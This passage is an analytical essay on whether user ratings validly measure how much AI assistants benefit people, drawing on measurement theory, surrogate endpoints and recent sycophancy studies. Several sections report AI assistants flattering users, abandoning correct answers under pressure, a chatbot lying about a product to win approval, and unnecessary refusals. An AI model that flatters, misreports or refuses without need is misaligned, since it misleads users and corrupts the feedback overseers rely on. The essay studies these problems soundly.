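*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that this concern with patterns of correlation is misplaced. It proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Research on validity should therefore study how the attribute affects the score.

For a spreadsheet formula, this process is easy to trace. The formula works, so the user sees the right total and is pleased. For the founder, the process stops early, because she gives the blunt correction a thumbs-down whether or not it helps her. On the figures used earlier, the correction leaves her 12 points better off than silence if the double count is real and 23 points worse off if it isn't.

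Under a strict reading of the causal account, an immediate rating can't measure most of the benefit of a correction, because that benefit arrives after the rating and later events can't cause earlier ones. The rating can at best share a cause with the benefit, as when a response is plainly accurate and so both pleases the user and serves them well. The rating would then be a forecast of benefit, not a measurement. A user's later opinion can be an effect of how things went, but benefit also depends on how things would have gone with another response, and a response that was never given can't affect anyone's opinion. An experiment comes closer to meeting the causal account, because if a researcher assigns users at random to one of two assistants, any difference in how the groups fare beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the difference between the assistants. The account then fits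 the comparison between groups, but not any single user's score.

Some philosophers who ground validity in causes conclude that it doesn't depend on the measure's purpose. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, questions whether validity can be unconditional in this way. The psychologist Samuel Messick had already tied validity much more closely to use in his influential 1989 account. He argued that validity belongs to the interpretations and uses of scores, and that judging it requires considering the consequences of those uses.

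Suppose two developers have the same ratings from the same users. One uses thumbs-downs only to choose conversations for staff to read, and the other trains an assistant to avoid them. When users give good advice a thumbs-down, the first developer loses some staff time. The second gets an assistant that gives less of that advice, and its ratings will then improve for the wrong reason. On Messick's view, evidence that supports the first use does not support the second. On Borsboom's, the causal link between benefit and ratings is a fact to establish before asking how to use the ratings. A developer can accept both points, because training changes which responses users see and therefore changes the process that produces the ratings.

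Even for Messick, a bad consequence counts against a measure only if it results from a fault in the measurement, such as sensitivity to something irrelevant. If a company trained an assistant on a perfect measure of benefit and lost subscribers who preferred flattery, the loss would hurt the company but would not be evidence that the measure was wrong.

### The missing criterion

No record exists of how much responses truly benefit users, so a developer can't check which measure comes closest. Even a researcher who compares randomly assigned groups has to score how well people are doing, and theories of well-being differ on what should count. More data of the same kind can't resolve that difference.

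Economists have long faced a similar problem in valuing clean rivers, which have no market price. They ask households in surveys whether they would vote for a cleaner river at a given tax, but they have no true value to check the answers against. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, argue that the tests economists developed for these surveys can also be used to evaluate language models. They took a published survey on water quality and asked six models to advise a four-person household on how to vote. The survey varied the improvement in water quality, the region, the household's income and the tax, which ran from $20 to $3,000 a year for five years. The models cast 16,200 votes in total.

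Some patterns of votes are plainly wrong, even though nobody knows the right vote. Support should fall as the tax rises, and a policy that delivers everything another does and more should be worth at least as much. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the first of these tests. In all 600 votes of the first round, which assumed an income of $75,000, it advised the household to accept the tax, even at $3,000 a year. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every such test that the researchers could score. Yet at the same income, their estimates of what the improvements were worth averaged about four and six times those from the human survey. Alexander and Kling conclude that "Consistency is not accuracy". A model could pass these tests by applying a rule of thumb, such as valuing the improvements at a fixed share of income.

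Similar tests would work on a proxy for benefit. Imagine that the founder's spreadsheet also omits a tax bill. A response that points out both errors should score at least as high as one that points out only the double count, provided that she is equally likely to act on it. If users score the fuller response lower because it contains more bad news, the score fails the test, and we can tell this without knowing the true benefit of either response. Alexander and Kling also borrow from economics the question of whether a survey rewards truthful answers. For a language model, they connect this question to sycophancy and ask whether the setup rewards telling users what they want to hear. A developer who trains an assistant on immediate ratings has to ask the same question about it.

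Tests of this kind can only rule measures out. A score could match every prediction in the founder's network and still give far too much weight to money, just as the newest models set a coherent but very high price for clean water.

Another approach is to combine many imperfect scores and extract what they have in common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines attempts to do this with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions for language models. Developers often treat a high score on a mathematics benchmark as proof of mathematical ability, although the model may have seen the questions in training or the answer key may contain mistakes. Statistical methods borrowed from intelligence research can estimate the abilities behind many such scores. Kearns finds that when these methods don't account for model size, the main "ability" they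 identify is largely a proxy for size. Similarly, if a developer pooled thumbs-ups, star ratings and side-by-side choices to measure benefit, the strongest common factor might be how agreeable the responses were to read.

### The Prentice condition and the surrogate paradox

Medical researchers have a more exact standard for substitute measures, because they often know what they would measure if they had time. A trial may need years to show whether a heart drug prevents deaths, so researchers look for a surrogate, an early measure from which they can infer the drug's effect on the later outcome. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) requires that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

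Write T for the action, such as giving a drug or choosing an assistant, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. Among the criteria that Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, sets out, T must affect both S and Y, and S must be related to Y. The most demanding part of Prentice's standard is the condition

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

Once we know the value of a perfect surrogate, also knowing which action someone received doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. If blood pressure were a perfect surrogate for strokes, two otherwise similar patients with the same blood pressure would have the same risk of stroke, whichever pill had lowered it.

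This condition failed for drugs that treat irregular heartbeats. Patients who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed those beats to save lives. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in the late 1980s, more patients died on some of these drugs than on a placebo. The drugs reduced the extra beats but could also provoke fatal rhythms, a danger that counting extra beats didn't measure. A patient whose heartbeat was regular because of the drugs was therefore in more danger than one whose heartbeat was regular without them.

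This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which an action improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, even though people with better surrogate scores tend to have better outcomes.

Flattery can do the same to ratings. In most conversations, a user gives a high rating because the response helped, so ratings and benefit rise together. Praise for the founder's inflated revenue would also raise her rating, but by pleasing her without leaving her better off. Among responses with the same high rating, more of those from an assistant that flatters will therefore have done no good than of those from one that doesn't. Knowing which assistant wrote a response then helps us predict its benefit even when we already know its rating, which violates Prentice's condition.

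Validating a rating on ordinary requests doesn't validate it for cases where the right help frustrates the user. In medicine, a surrogate measure that works for one treatment is a reasonable guide only to other treatments that researchers expect to act through the same pathway. Ratings have a similar limit, because users give a thumbs-up to a formula because it works but to flattery because it pleases them.

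### Two assistants with 1,000 conversations each

An example with invented numbers shows how a rating can seem to work well even when the wrong assistant gets the higher rating. A candid assistant and a pleasing one have 1,000 conversations each. They behave alike in 900 of them. In the other 100, the right help is frustrating, and the candid assistant gives it while the pleasing one tells users what they want to hear. The benefit scores compare both assistants with the same alternative, such as no response, and the ratings are out of 5.

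| Conversations | Number | Benefit | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, useful response (each assistant) | 450 | 2 | 5 |
| Ordinary, useless response (each assistant) | 450 | 0 | 3 |
| Frustrating cases, candid assistant | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| Frustrating cases, pleasing assistant | 100 | −1 | 4.5 |
| Mean for the candid assistant | 1,000 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Mean for the pleasing assistant | 1,000 | 0.8 | 4.05 |

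In the ordinary conversations, both assistants average a benefit of 1 and a rating of 4. The candid assistant's mean rating is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8, and the pleasing one's is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 4.05. Mean benefit is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for the candid assistant and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 for the pleasing one. A developer who chooses by ratings would release the pleasing assistant, although its mean benefit is a third lower.

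Yet across all 2,000 conversations, ratings and benefit are clearly related. Their covariance is 0.65 and their standard deviations are about 1.05 and 1.14, so the correlation is 0.65 / (1.05 × 1.14), or about 0.54. Many psychologists would accept a correlation of that size as evidence that a questionnaire is valid.

A high correlation between ratings and benefit across conversations doesn't ensure that ratings favor the better assistant. The correlation here mostly reflects the 1,800 ordinary conversations, where ratings follow benefit perfectly. The assistants differ only in the remaining 200, where the higher rating always goes with the lower benefit. If only 1% of conversations were of this kind, the correlation would rise to about 0.95, but the ratings would still favor the pleasing assistant, by 4.005 to 3.98.

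The correlation between ratings and benefit also depends on which assistant's conversations the developer studies. It is about 0.43 for the candid assistant alone and 0.75 for the pleasing one, whose flattery disturbs the general pattern less. A company that had released the pleasing assistant and studied its conversations would therefore find stronger support for using ratings to measure benefit than a company that had released the candid one.

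The example violates Prentice's condition once the ratings are as coarse as real ones. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to any response they would rate 4 or higher and a thumbs-down to the rest. The candid assistant gets a thumbs-up in 45% of conversations and the pleasing one in 55%. Among responses with a thumbs-up, the mean benefit is 2 for the candid assistant and about 1.45 for the pleasing one. Among those with a thumbs-down, it is about 0.55 and 0. The candid assistant's responses therefore do more good on average at either rating, even though the pleasing assistant gets more thumbs-ups.

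The full ratings in the table meet the condition. Each rating occurs with only one level of benefit, so anyone with the table could work out the benefit from the rating without knowing which assistant wrote the response. But they would have to read a 2 as the best result and a 4.5 as the worst. For a higher score to indicate more benefit, benefit must also rise with the rating. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* (Berger, 2004) raises the same concern about medicine, where a better surrogate score may not in itself benefit the patient, and researchers have to ask how far it implies an improvement in the outcome that matters.

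Cardiologists could discover their mistake by counting deaths, but no developer has a direct measure of benefit. A developer who checks ratings against money lost, or against how users feel a month later, learns only whether ratings are a good surrogate for those outcomes. Combining several surrogates would help only if flattery didn't raise them all.

### Whether construct validation avoids theory

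Well-being questionnaires are the obvious candidates for the missing measure of benefit, and researchers usually defend them by construct validation. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) consider the method sound in principle. As they describe it, researchers accept a measure if it starts from a plausible idea of the construct, if people's answers to its questions are related in the expected way, and if its scores fit what else is known. But they object that in practice researchers focus on the statistics and neglect the theory.

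One of Alexandrova and Haybron's examples is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people to judge their lives in five questions. A single statistical factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the answers, and the scale's creators took this as a sign that the questions measure one thing. They also compared the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois with ratings from an interview about how active these people were and how keen to keep learning. The correlation was 0.43, which Alexandrova and Haybron call adequate by the field's standards. It is lower than the correlation in the example of the two assistants.

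Their main argument is that evidence of this kind rules out too few measures. Almost all the things people associate with a good life correlate with each other, so two measures could both show plausible correlations with money, health and friendship and still give different answers about which matters most. People's judgements of their life as a whole follow income more closely, while their reports of daily feelings follow things like being treated with respect and having friends to count on. Some researchers have preferred judgements of life as a whole because they respond more to living conditions. But if hedonism is true, well-being may not depend much on those conditions. Correlations can't show which measure is better without some view of what well-being is.

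They also criticize how researchers choose the questions. The PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire, asks people whether they feel attentive, alert or inspired, but not whether they feel joy, sadness or anxiety. Its creators started from a long list of English mood words and removed those that added little statistically. A developer could easily make the same mistake by building a feedback form from the words users most often apply to responses. The form might ask whether a response was clear, friendly and quick, and the answers might correlate well, but it might never ask whether the response prevented a mistake, because the founder who most needed that question wouldn't have known the answer.

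Alexandrova and Haybron therefore want researchers to assess a measure's "normative validity", the extent to which it reflects what is important about its construct. At the very least, they say, it should count against a measure if what it measures isn't important under any theory of well-being.

A defender of construct validation can reply that this is a reason to do it properly, not to give it up. Cronbach and Meehl already required an explicit theory that others could accept or reject. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack calls for more construct validation, with better tests. He complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test measures rigorously against a nomological network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

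A modest theory of well-being may be enough to support a measure of benefit, even while philosophers disagree about what well-being is. In the post *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova takes the case of refugee children travelling through Europe alone in winter. They differ, but nearly all of them need safety, food and care, and a child without these is doing very badly by any reasonable standard. She calls this a mid-level theory, meaning one for a particular group of people in a particular situation. One could write something similar for founders about to meet an investor. They need a page they can present and figures that will withstand scrutiny, and they need to know in time if their business is losing money. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists could all accept that much, and it is enough to class flattery about a double-counted figure as a failure.

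This reply works only where people with different theories of well-being can agree. *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* points out that appeals to construct validation assume that theories of well-being can be revised in light of data. Someone who accepts hedonism on purely philosophical grounds will not give it up because a questionnaire correlates with income. Theories of well-being also disagree about whether painful knowledge would be good for the man who wants to read his partner's messages, so there is no agreed short list of needs to start from in his case. A researcher could still measure his mood, his satisfaction with his life and whether the relationship lasted. If these measures conflicted, the researcher would have to choose between them on philosophical grounds, and should do so before seeing which assistant the choice would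 favor.

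## Ratings given straight after the response

Immediate ratings are cheap to collect, but the main argument for them is about authority. Users are usually the best judges of their own affairs, so a developer who wants to know whether a response helped should ask them. The argument has three premises:

1. Users know what they are trying to achieve.
2. They can tell whether a response serves that aim.
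3. They report their verdict sincerely.

If all three hold, a higher rating means that the response served the user's aims better. Inferring that it also benefited the user more requires assuming that users aim at their own good. Economists rely on much the same assumptions when they infer people's welfare from what they buy. If someone chooses the blue coat, that is evidence that it is better for her, provided she is choosing for herself and is a reasonable judge of coats. Such preferences are only evidence of welfare, and they are weaker evidence when the conditions fail.

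The argument works well for the three twin cases, where each user knew a fact that the assistant got wrong or disregarded. Overruling their thumbs-down ratings would have been a mistake in all three. A panel of accountants could easily make that mistake with the founder whose figures were sound if they never asked her what her columns meant.

### The premises and the three users

The first premise holds for the founder who did count revenue twice, because she wants the investor's money and knows it. The third holds too, because she sincerely believes that the assistant got her revenue wrong. The second premise fails. Founders who most need correcting are the least able to see that the correction is right. The correction benefits her only because she doesn't know about the mistake, and whatever led her to make it, such as a belief that an invoice and its payment are separate income, also makes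 the correction look wrong to her.

This point has limits, because people often recognize a mistake once someone points to it, even if they could never have found it alone. If the founder followed one payment through both columns, she would probably agree with the assistant within minutes. But she may well rate the response before she checks. On the figures used earlier, a blunt correction does more good than silence only if the assistant has more than about a 66% chance of being right. A founder who trusts her own bookkeeping might put that chance at 50%. A thumbs-down from her would then be honest and reasonable, and so would one from her twin.

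The case of the employee who lost a promotion is a problem for the first premise. He knows that he wants to resign tonight, and he can see at once that the assistant hasn't written the letter. It is less clear that he knows, at eleven at night, what he wants from the next few years. A developer can learn from his thumbs-down that the response didn't give him what he wanted that night, but can learn little about whether it served his longer-term aims.

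All three premises hold for the man who suspects his partner. He knows what he wants, sees that he hasn't got it and rates the response accordingly. But the further assumption that he is aiming at his own good fails, because reading the messages might be bad for him.

Even a sincere thumbs-down can be hard to interpret, because users aren't asked to rate anything specific. The founder might sincerely press it because she thinks the figure is wrong or because nobody tidied her page, but she would be judging the correction only in the first case.

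### What raters reward

Users who can't judge a response directly might still rate it accurately if they relied on signs that usually go with quality. Psychologists describe such judgements with the lens model, in which a reader infers something hidden, such as accuracy, from visible cues. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, estimated how strongly various cues are associated with ratings.

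Chen and colleagues used PRISM, a public dataset that other researchers collected in late 2023. The 1,396 participants first scored, from 0 to 100, how much they cared about qualities such as being factual, helpful or safe. They then held up to seven conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 rated responses from 21 models. Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same message from the same person, so a generous rater or an easy question couldn't explain the differences. They also adjusted for which model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen.

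Length had the strongest association with ratings. A response one standard deviation longer than the others was rated 5.56 points higher. The same increase was associated with a rating 3.69 points higher for similarity to the prompt, 1.93 points higher for lists and headings, and 2.14 points lower for refusals and disclaimers. Words of caution had almost no association with ratings (0.05 points), although participants had given safety an average importance of 80.5.

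Participants also judged longer responses to be more factual, but these judgments were almost unrelated to the density of numbers and names, a rough measure of how much information a response contained. The reasons they gave for their choices closely matched the qualities they had perceived and were only weakly related to features such as length. Someone could therefore sincerely report choosing a response for its accuracy when its length had helped make it seem accurate.

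Longer responses may deserve some of this reward. The models had a length limit, and the median response was only 57 words, so a longer answer often contained more of what a person needed. Many participants seem to have agreed. Chen and colleagues used simple rules to search their written comments and found that 24% had asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, while only 7% had asked for a shorter one. People who asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight when they rated other conversations, which suggests they had some insight into their own preferences.

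Participants also agreed to some extent on the broader qualities. Those who cared more about a quality than others gave relatively higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on it. But this is agreement between people's impressions, and many people can make the same mistake, such as taking a long response for an accurate one.

All the measured features, together with the model and the screen position, explained only about a quarter of the variation in ratings within conversations, where the best and worst responses were typically 52 points apart. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in benefit that a word count can't detect. The researchers also didn't assess whether the responses were accurate or the refusals justified. If most of the refusals were unnecessary, their lower ratings were fair.

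### Ratings of an assistant that disagrees

An experiment can come closer to the founder's case by varying how readily an assistant disagrees. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did this by giving one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions:

- The objective version put accuracy before agreement. It pointed out problems in the user's reasoning and kept its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it, but it had to remain respectful.
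- The soft-sycophantic version looked for what was reasonable in the user's view and disagreed very gently.
- The hard-sycophantic version agreed with the user even at the expense of accuracy.
- The baseline version had no special instructions.

The four versions scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary knowledge questions. But when a user repeatedly challenged the model's answer and argued for a different one, the versions' accuracy ranged from 8.7% to 81.9%.

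Two experiments then measured how people responded. In the first, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, and rated that version on five-point scales. In the second, 198 people each drafted two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors, and revised them after getting feedback from one of the versions. Another language model graded the drafts out of 5 without knowing which version had given the feedback.

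| Version | Accuracy after repeated challenges | Respect rating, relative to objective | Satisfaction rating, relative to objective | Average gain in writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | n/a | n/a | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

The version that best withstood pressure got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and people also trusted it less than the baseline. But the ratings and the accuracy scores come from different tasks. The discussions were about contested policies, so there was usually no error like the double count to correct. Someone who wants to think aloud about a four-day week may gain nothing from an assistant that argues back. People ended up less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version,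 compared with 3.6% for the baseline. Whether this helped them depends on whether they had been overconfident.

The writing experiment measured the quality of the final emails, which is closer to benefit, and found no detectable difference between the versions. After adjustment for the first drafts, emails written with the objective version scored 0.027 points higher than those written with the baseline. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.126 to 0.179, so an average advantage of more than about a fifth of a point is unlikely. People who used the objective version also added about 15 words per email, compared with about 9 for the baseline. A lower rating would have been fair if the objective version's feedback annoyed them as much as its arguments seem to have annoyed people in the discussions. However, a complaint about headphones is unlikely to contain a mistake as serious as the founder's,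 and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the emails may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline. The baseline was already agreeable, taking the user's side 71.7% of the time on one set of questions, when a neutral model would do so about half the time. This suggests that making such an assistant more candid would lower its ratings, though more flattery wouldn't necessarily raise them. Flattery may still raise ratings elsewhere, since early users seemed to like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI soon withdrew for sycophancy.

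Repeated criticism can also frustrate people who want to learn. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), a randomized study with more than 90 novice counselors, some participants found the AI's feedback encouraging. Others felt overwhelmed because it criticized most of their responses, and one was upset that it kept making the same point. Several also thought, perhaps rightly, that it called for an unrealistic amount of empathetic reflection.

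### False answers and refusals

A refusal gives the user even less than a correction does. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of refusals with ratings of true and false answers. The 599 participants, all in the United States, each read 18 questions on topics such as health, law and finance, along with an AI response to each. The researchers had checked which answers were true and instructed models to write the false ones. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the 18 responses were refusals such as "I'm unable to answer that question."

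Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5, and also rated the accuracy of the true and false answers. In every group that saw refusals, true answers satisfied people most, followed by false answers and then refusals. Participants could spot the false answers to some extent, rating them about 0.8 points lower than the true ones for accuracy and about 0.75 points lower for satisfaction. But satisfaction with refusals was almost two points lower than with true and false answers taken together. Refusals without an explanation averaged 1.23 when rare and 1.24 when frequent.

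A developer who trained an assistant only on ratings like these would teach it to guess. Let q be the chance that a guess is right, and let T, F and R be the average ratings of true answers, false answers and refusals. A guess gets an average rating of

qT + (1 − q)F.

T and F are both higher than R, so guessing beats refusing for any q, even if the guess is certain to be wrong.

An assistant must be surer of its answer for a guess to benefit the user than for it to earn a better rating than a refusal. Suppose a true answer leaves the user 1 point better off than a refusal, and a false one leaves them 3 points worse off. If the answer has probability q of being true, guessing is better for the user only when q − 3(1 − q) is above zero, so q must be above 75%. Below that, refusing helps the user more, even though it frustrates them.

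The participants may not have misjudged anything, however. The researchers asked them how satisfied they were with the AI's answer, and "not at all" is a sensible reply when the AI hasn't given one. Participants also hadn't asked the questions themselves and didn't have to act on the responses, so a false answer did them little harm. Someone who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together might value an admission of ignorance much more.

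It is also unclear what the refusals should be compared with. Every question had a known answer, so participants had some reason to see a refusal as a failure. A refusal was worse than the true answer, but better than the false answer if that would have misled them. A satisfaction score doesn't show which of the two a participant was comparing the refusal with.

After reading all 18 responses, participants rated the system as a whole on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. The groups' average ratings didn't differ significantly, even when 4 of the 18 responses were refusals. But people with a strong need for cognitive closure (a dislike of uncertainty) rated the system that never refused about 0.4 points higher than the systems that sometimes refused. They were also less able than others to tell true answers from false ones.

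Claude's thumbs ratings can cover a long conversation, and the overall result suggests that a few refusals may have little effect on such a rating. But the suspicious man might make only one request and be refused, with no useful answers to offset the refusal.

His refusal also differs from the ones in this experiment because the assistant can answer but declines for ethical reasons. Nahar and colleagues report that an earlier study by Pasch found that users penalized such refusals substantially compared with ordinary responses. Another, by Zheng and colleagues, found that users consistently preferred full compliance to any way of refusing. We would expect these findings if users often marked down good refusals, but also if most of the refusals were unnecessary. To find out which, a researcher would first have to decide which refusals were justified without relying on the users' reactions.

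### Advice that takes the other person's side

An assistant that gives advice can please a user without saying anything false, by taking their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this in three experiments with 2,405 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants read an AI response that either endorsed the person's behavior or agreed with the forum's users. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant.

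In all three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again.

The sycophantic response also made participants feel more in the right than the critical one did, by about 62% and 43% in the imagined dilemmas and 25% in the real conflicts. It made them less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their own behavior, by about 28% and 21% in the imagined dilemmas and 10% in the real conflicts. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received the critical response apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one.

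The researchers measured users' intentions and conviction soon after the exchange. They didn't find out who later apologized or whether anyone's relationships suffered, so the experiments don't show whether these changes made users worse off. If they did, the experiments would be clear examples of ratings favoring the less beneficial response.

There was also no neutral response for comparison, so the results show how the two assistants differ but not whether using the sycophantic one was worse than asking nobody. The sycophantic assistant may have made people less willing to apologize, or the critical one may have made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues note that participants often took "neutral" responses as implicit approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to create.

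In the imagined dilemmas, the forum's verdict provides some standard for who was wrong. A participant who felt justified after reading praise had probably been misled, though only about someone else's quarrel. The real conflicts mattered more to participants but had no verdict. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng and colleagues say they deliberately looked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Some of these participants may have been right to feel justified. More conviction could even benefit someone who always apologizes to a bullying relative.

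An apology also benefits the person who receives it. It is reasonable to infer from ordinary life that the user usually benefits too, because most people are better off when they make up with their friends, but the experiments didn't test this. They are strong evidence that users rate sycophantic advice more highly, and weaker evidence that such advice leaves them worse off.

People may also be unable to tell when an assistant is taking their side. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants considered the sycophantic and nonsycophantic assistants equally objective. This counts against the second premise of the argument for ratings. Someone who wants an outside opinion on a quarrel can't tell whether they got one if agreement looks impartial to them.

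A longer experiment, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), did include a neutral assistant. For three weeks, its 1,364 participants either discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or used no AI as a control group. People usually prefer to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the sycophantic assistant than among those with the neutral one. The paper attributes the difference partly to participants feeling understood and partly to their finding the conversations helpful. People are therefore drawn to a sycophantic assistant partly because they feel helped, which is also what developers hope ratings will measure.

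### Evidence that users don't always reward agreement

In other settings, people seem quite willing to hear reasons against what they were planning to do. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied AI advice with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The assistant was sycophantic by several measures. It used flattering language and gave a disproportionate number of reasons for whatever the participant was already inclined to do. Its advice still moved participants away from their initial leanings on average, which most of the experts the researchers surveyed had not expected. Making the assistant more sycophantic weakened this effect, and participants did not prefer the more sycophantic advice.

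The results may differ from those of the experiments on personal conflicts because people had different things at stake. Hearing that another option has advantages doesn't require someone to conclude that they behaved badly, as hearing that they wronged a friend might. The employee's case has elements of both, since whether to resign is a practical decision, but he is also angry about how his employer treated him and may hear advice to wait as a defense of the employer.

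People also say that they value accuracy. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they expect of AI. PRISM participants gave factual responses an average importance of 88.7 out of 100. Participants who rated true and false answers also preferred the true ones. People find it harder to reward accuracy when it comes with a refusal or a criticism, or when they can't recognize it.

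A strong preference for one source of advice may have little to do with how much that advice helps. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated an AI's advice as more convincing than a human's (5.01 to 3.45 on average) and higher in quality (3.72 to 2.63). Yet neither kind of advice changed what participants did when they had an incentive to choose well. Their confidence in their decisions also didn't differ significantly between those advised by the AI, by a person or by nobody. The higher ratings were therefore not evidence that the AI's advice led to better decisions, though advice can also help people in other ways, such as by reassuring them.

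### How far explanation and tone remove the penalty

Improving the way an assistant corrects or refuses people may not be enough to make their ratings reliable. Nahar and colleagues gave some participants a short reason with each refusal, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. When refusals were rare, adding a reason raised average satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When they were frequent, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. Explained refusals still satisfied people less than false answers did.

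A warmer style may affect users less than taking their side does. In one of their experiments with imagined dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues varied both whose side the responses took and whether they sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on ratings of quality or on how far participants felt they were in the right. But sycophancy raised moral trust, which is belief in the assistant's integrity, less when the style was warm.

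Warmth is different from tact, since a friendly response can still be blunt. But instructions to be tactful were not enough to remove the ratings penalty in two cases. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the researchers had instructed the critical AI to be polite. The objective assistant in the policy discussions also had instructions to remain respectful, yet people rated it lowest for respect.

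The soft-sycophantic assistant in those discussions disagreed very gently and got a respect rating 0.71 points higher than the objective one. Its gentleness may not explain the higher rating, because it also gave way more easily. After repeated challenges, its accuracy was 44.7%, compared with 81.9% for the objective assistant. Naveed and Fain say they can't tell whether people were responding to the agreement, the tone or both.

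An experiment could separate the two by making the same correction bluntly to some founders and gently to others. Half of the founders should have counted revenue twice and half should have sound figures, so that half of the corrections are false. Suppose the gentle version raised the average rating from 2 to 4 for both true and false corrections. The penalty for correcting people would have almost disappeared, so a developer could learn from the ratings how to phrase a correction. But the ratings wouldn't help the developer decide when to make one, because they would be the same whether or not the correction was true.

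The explained refusals raise the same concern. The researchers chose the reasons, which didn't describe anything that had happened inside the model, but the reasons still made rare refusals more satisfying. An assistant trained on such ratings could learn to give reasons that sound good whether or not they are true.

An explanation that users can check might help more. If the assistant names a customer whose March invoice appears again as an April payment, the founder can look at the two entries and see the mistake. Her twin can look at the entries the assistant names, find a first subscription and a renewal, and see that the assistant is wrong. If both founders rate the correction after looking, their ratings can differ because one correction was right and the other was wrong. The employee can't check the advice to wait in the same way tonight, because whether it is right depends partly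 on how he will feel about the promotion in the morning.

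## The user's own later judgement

The founder may think differently about the correction once the investor's accountant has checked her figures. As with her immediate rating, the person judging the response is the one who has to live with the result. But by then she knows something about that result, so she can better tell whether the response served her aims.

The user's later judgement can also cover things that are hard for others to measure. If the employee waits until morning and keeps his job, a researcher can look up his salary, but only he can say what it is like to take orders from the colleague who got the promotion.

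### Training an assistant with hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an assistant becomes more useful when it is trained on judgements made after the consequences of its help. In their model, a user talks to an assistant, acts on the conversation and then experiences the consequences. The user's utility is the sum of how good those consequences are by the user's own preferences, with later ones counting slightly less.

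An immediate rating is based on the utility that users expect, given what they believe at the end of the conversation. Liang and colleagues call this the foresight value. Their hindsight value is the utility predicted by a separate model of the world that doesn't use the assistant's claims.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable one is worth 1 to them and an unsuitable one −1. A chatbot tells them that the cheapest set has 8K, and they are 90% sure of this, so the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. If the set is only 4K, the hindsight value is −1. The chatbot's lie raised the customer's expectations without making the television any better. Training on immediate ratings can reward the chatbot for this lie, while training on later judgements encourages it to recommend a set the customer will want to keep.

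The main experiment used a shopping task like this one. A customer chooses among three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see the features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer needs a particular feature and may also want the lowest price. Liang and colleagues define the utility of the customer's choice as:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
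- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product is suitable.

For example, if the cheapest 8K television costs $1,438 and the customer buys another 8K set for $1,860, the utility is 1,438 / 1,860, or about 0.77.

Collecting thousands of real purchases and regrets would be slow, so a large language model simulated the customers during training. It interacted with two chatbots and chose between them, either straight after the conversations or after a simulation of what happened next. The model was a reasonable substitute for people in a simple task, as its choice matched the majority's in all ten scenarios that the researchers also gave to people.

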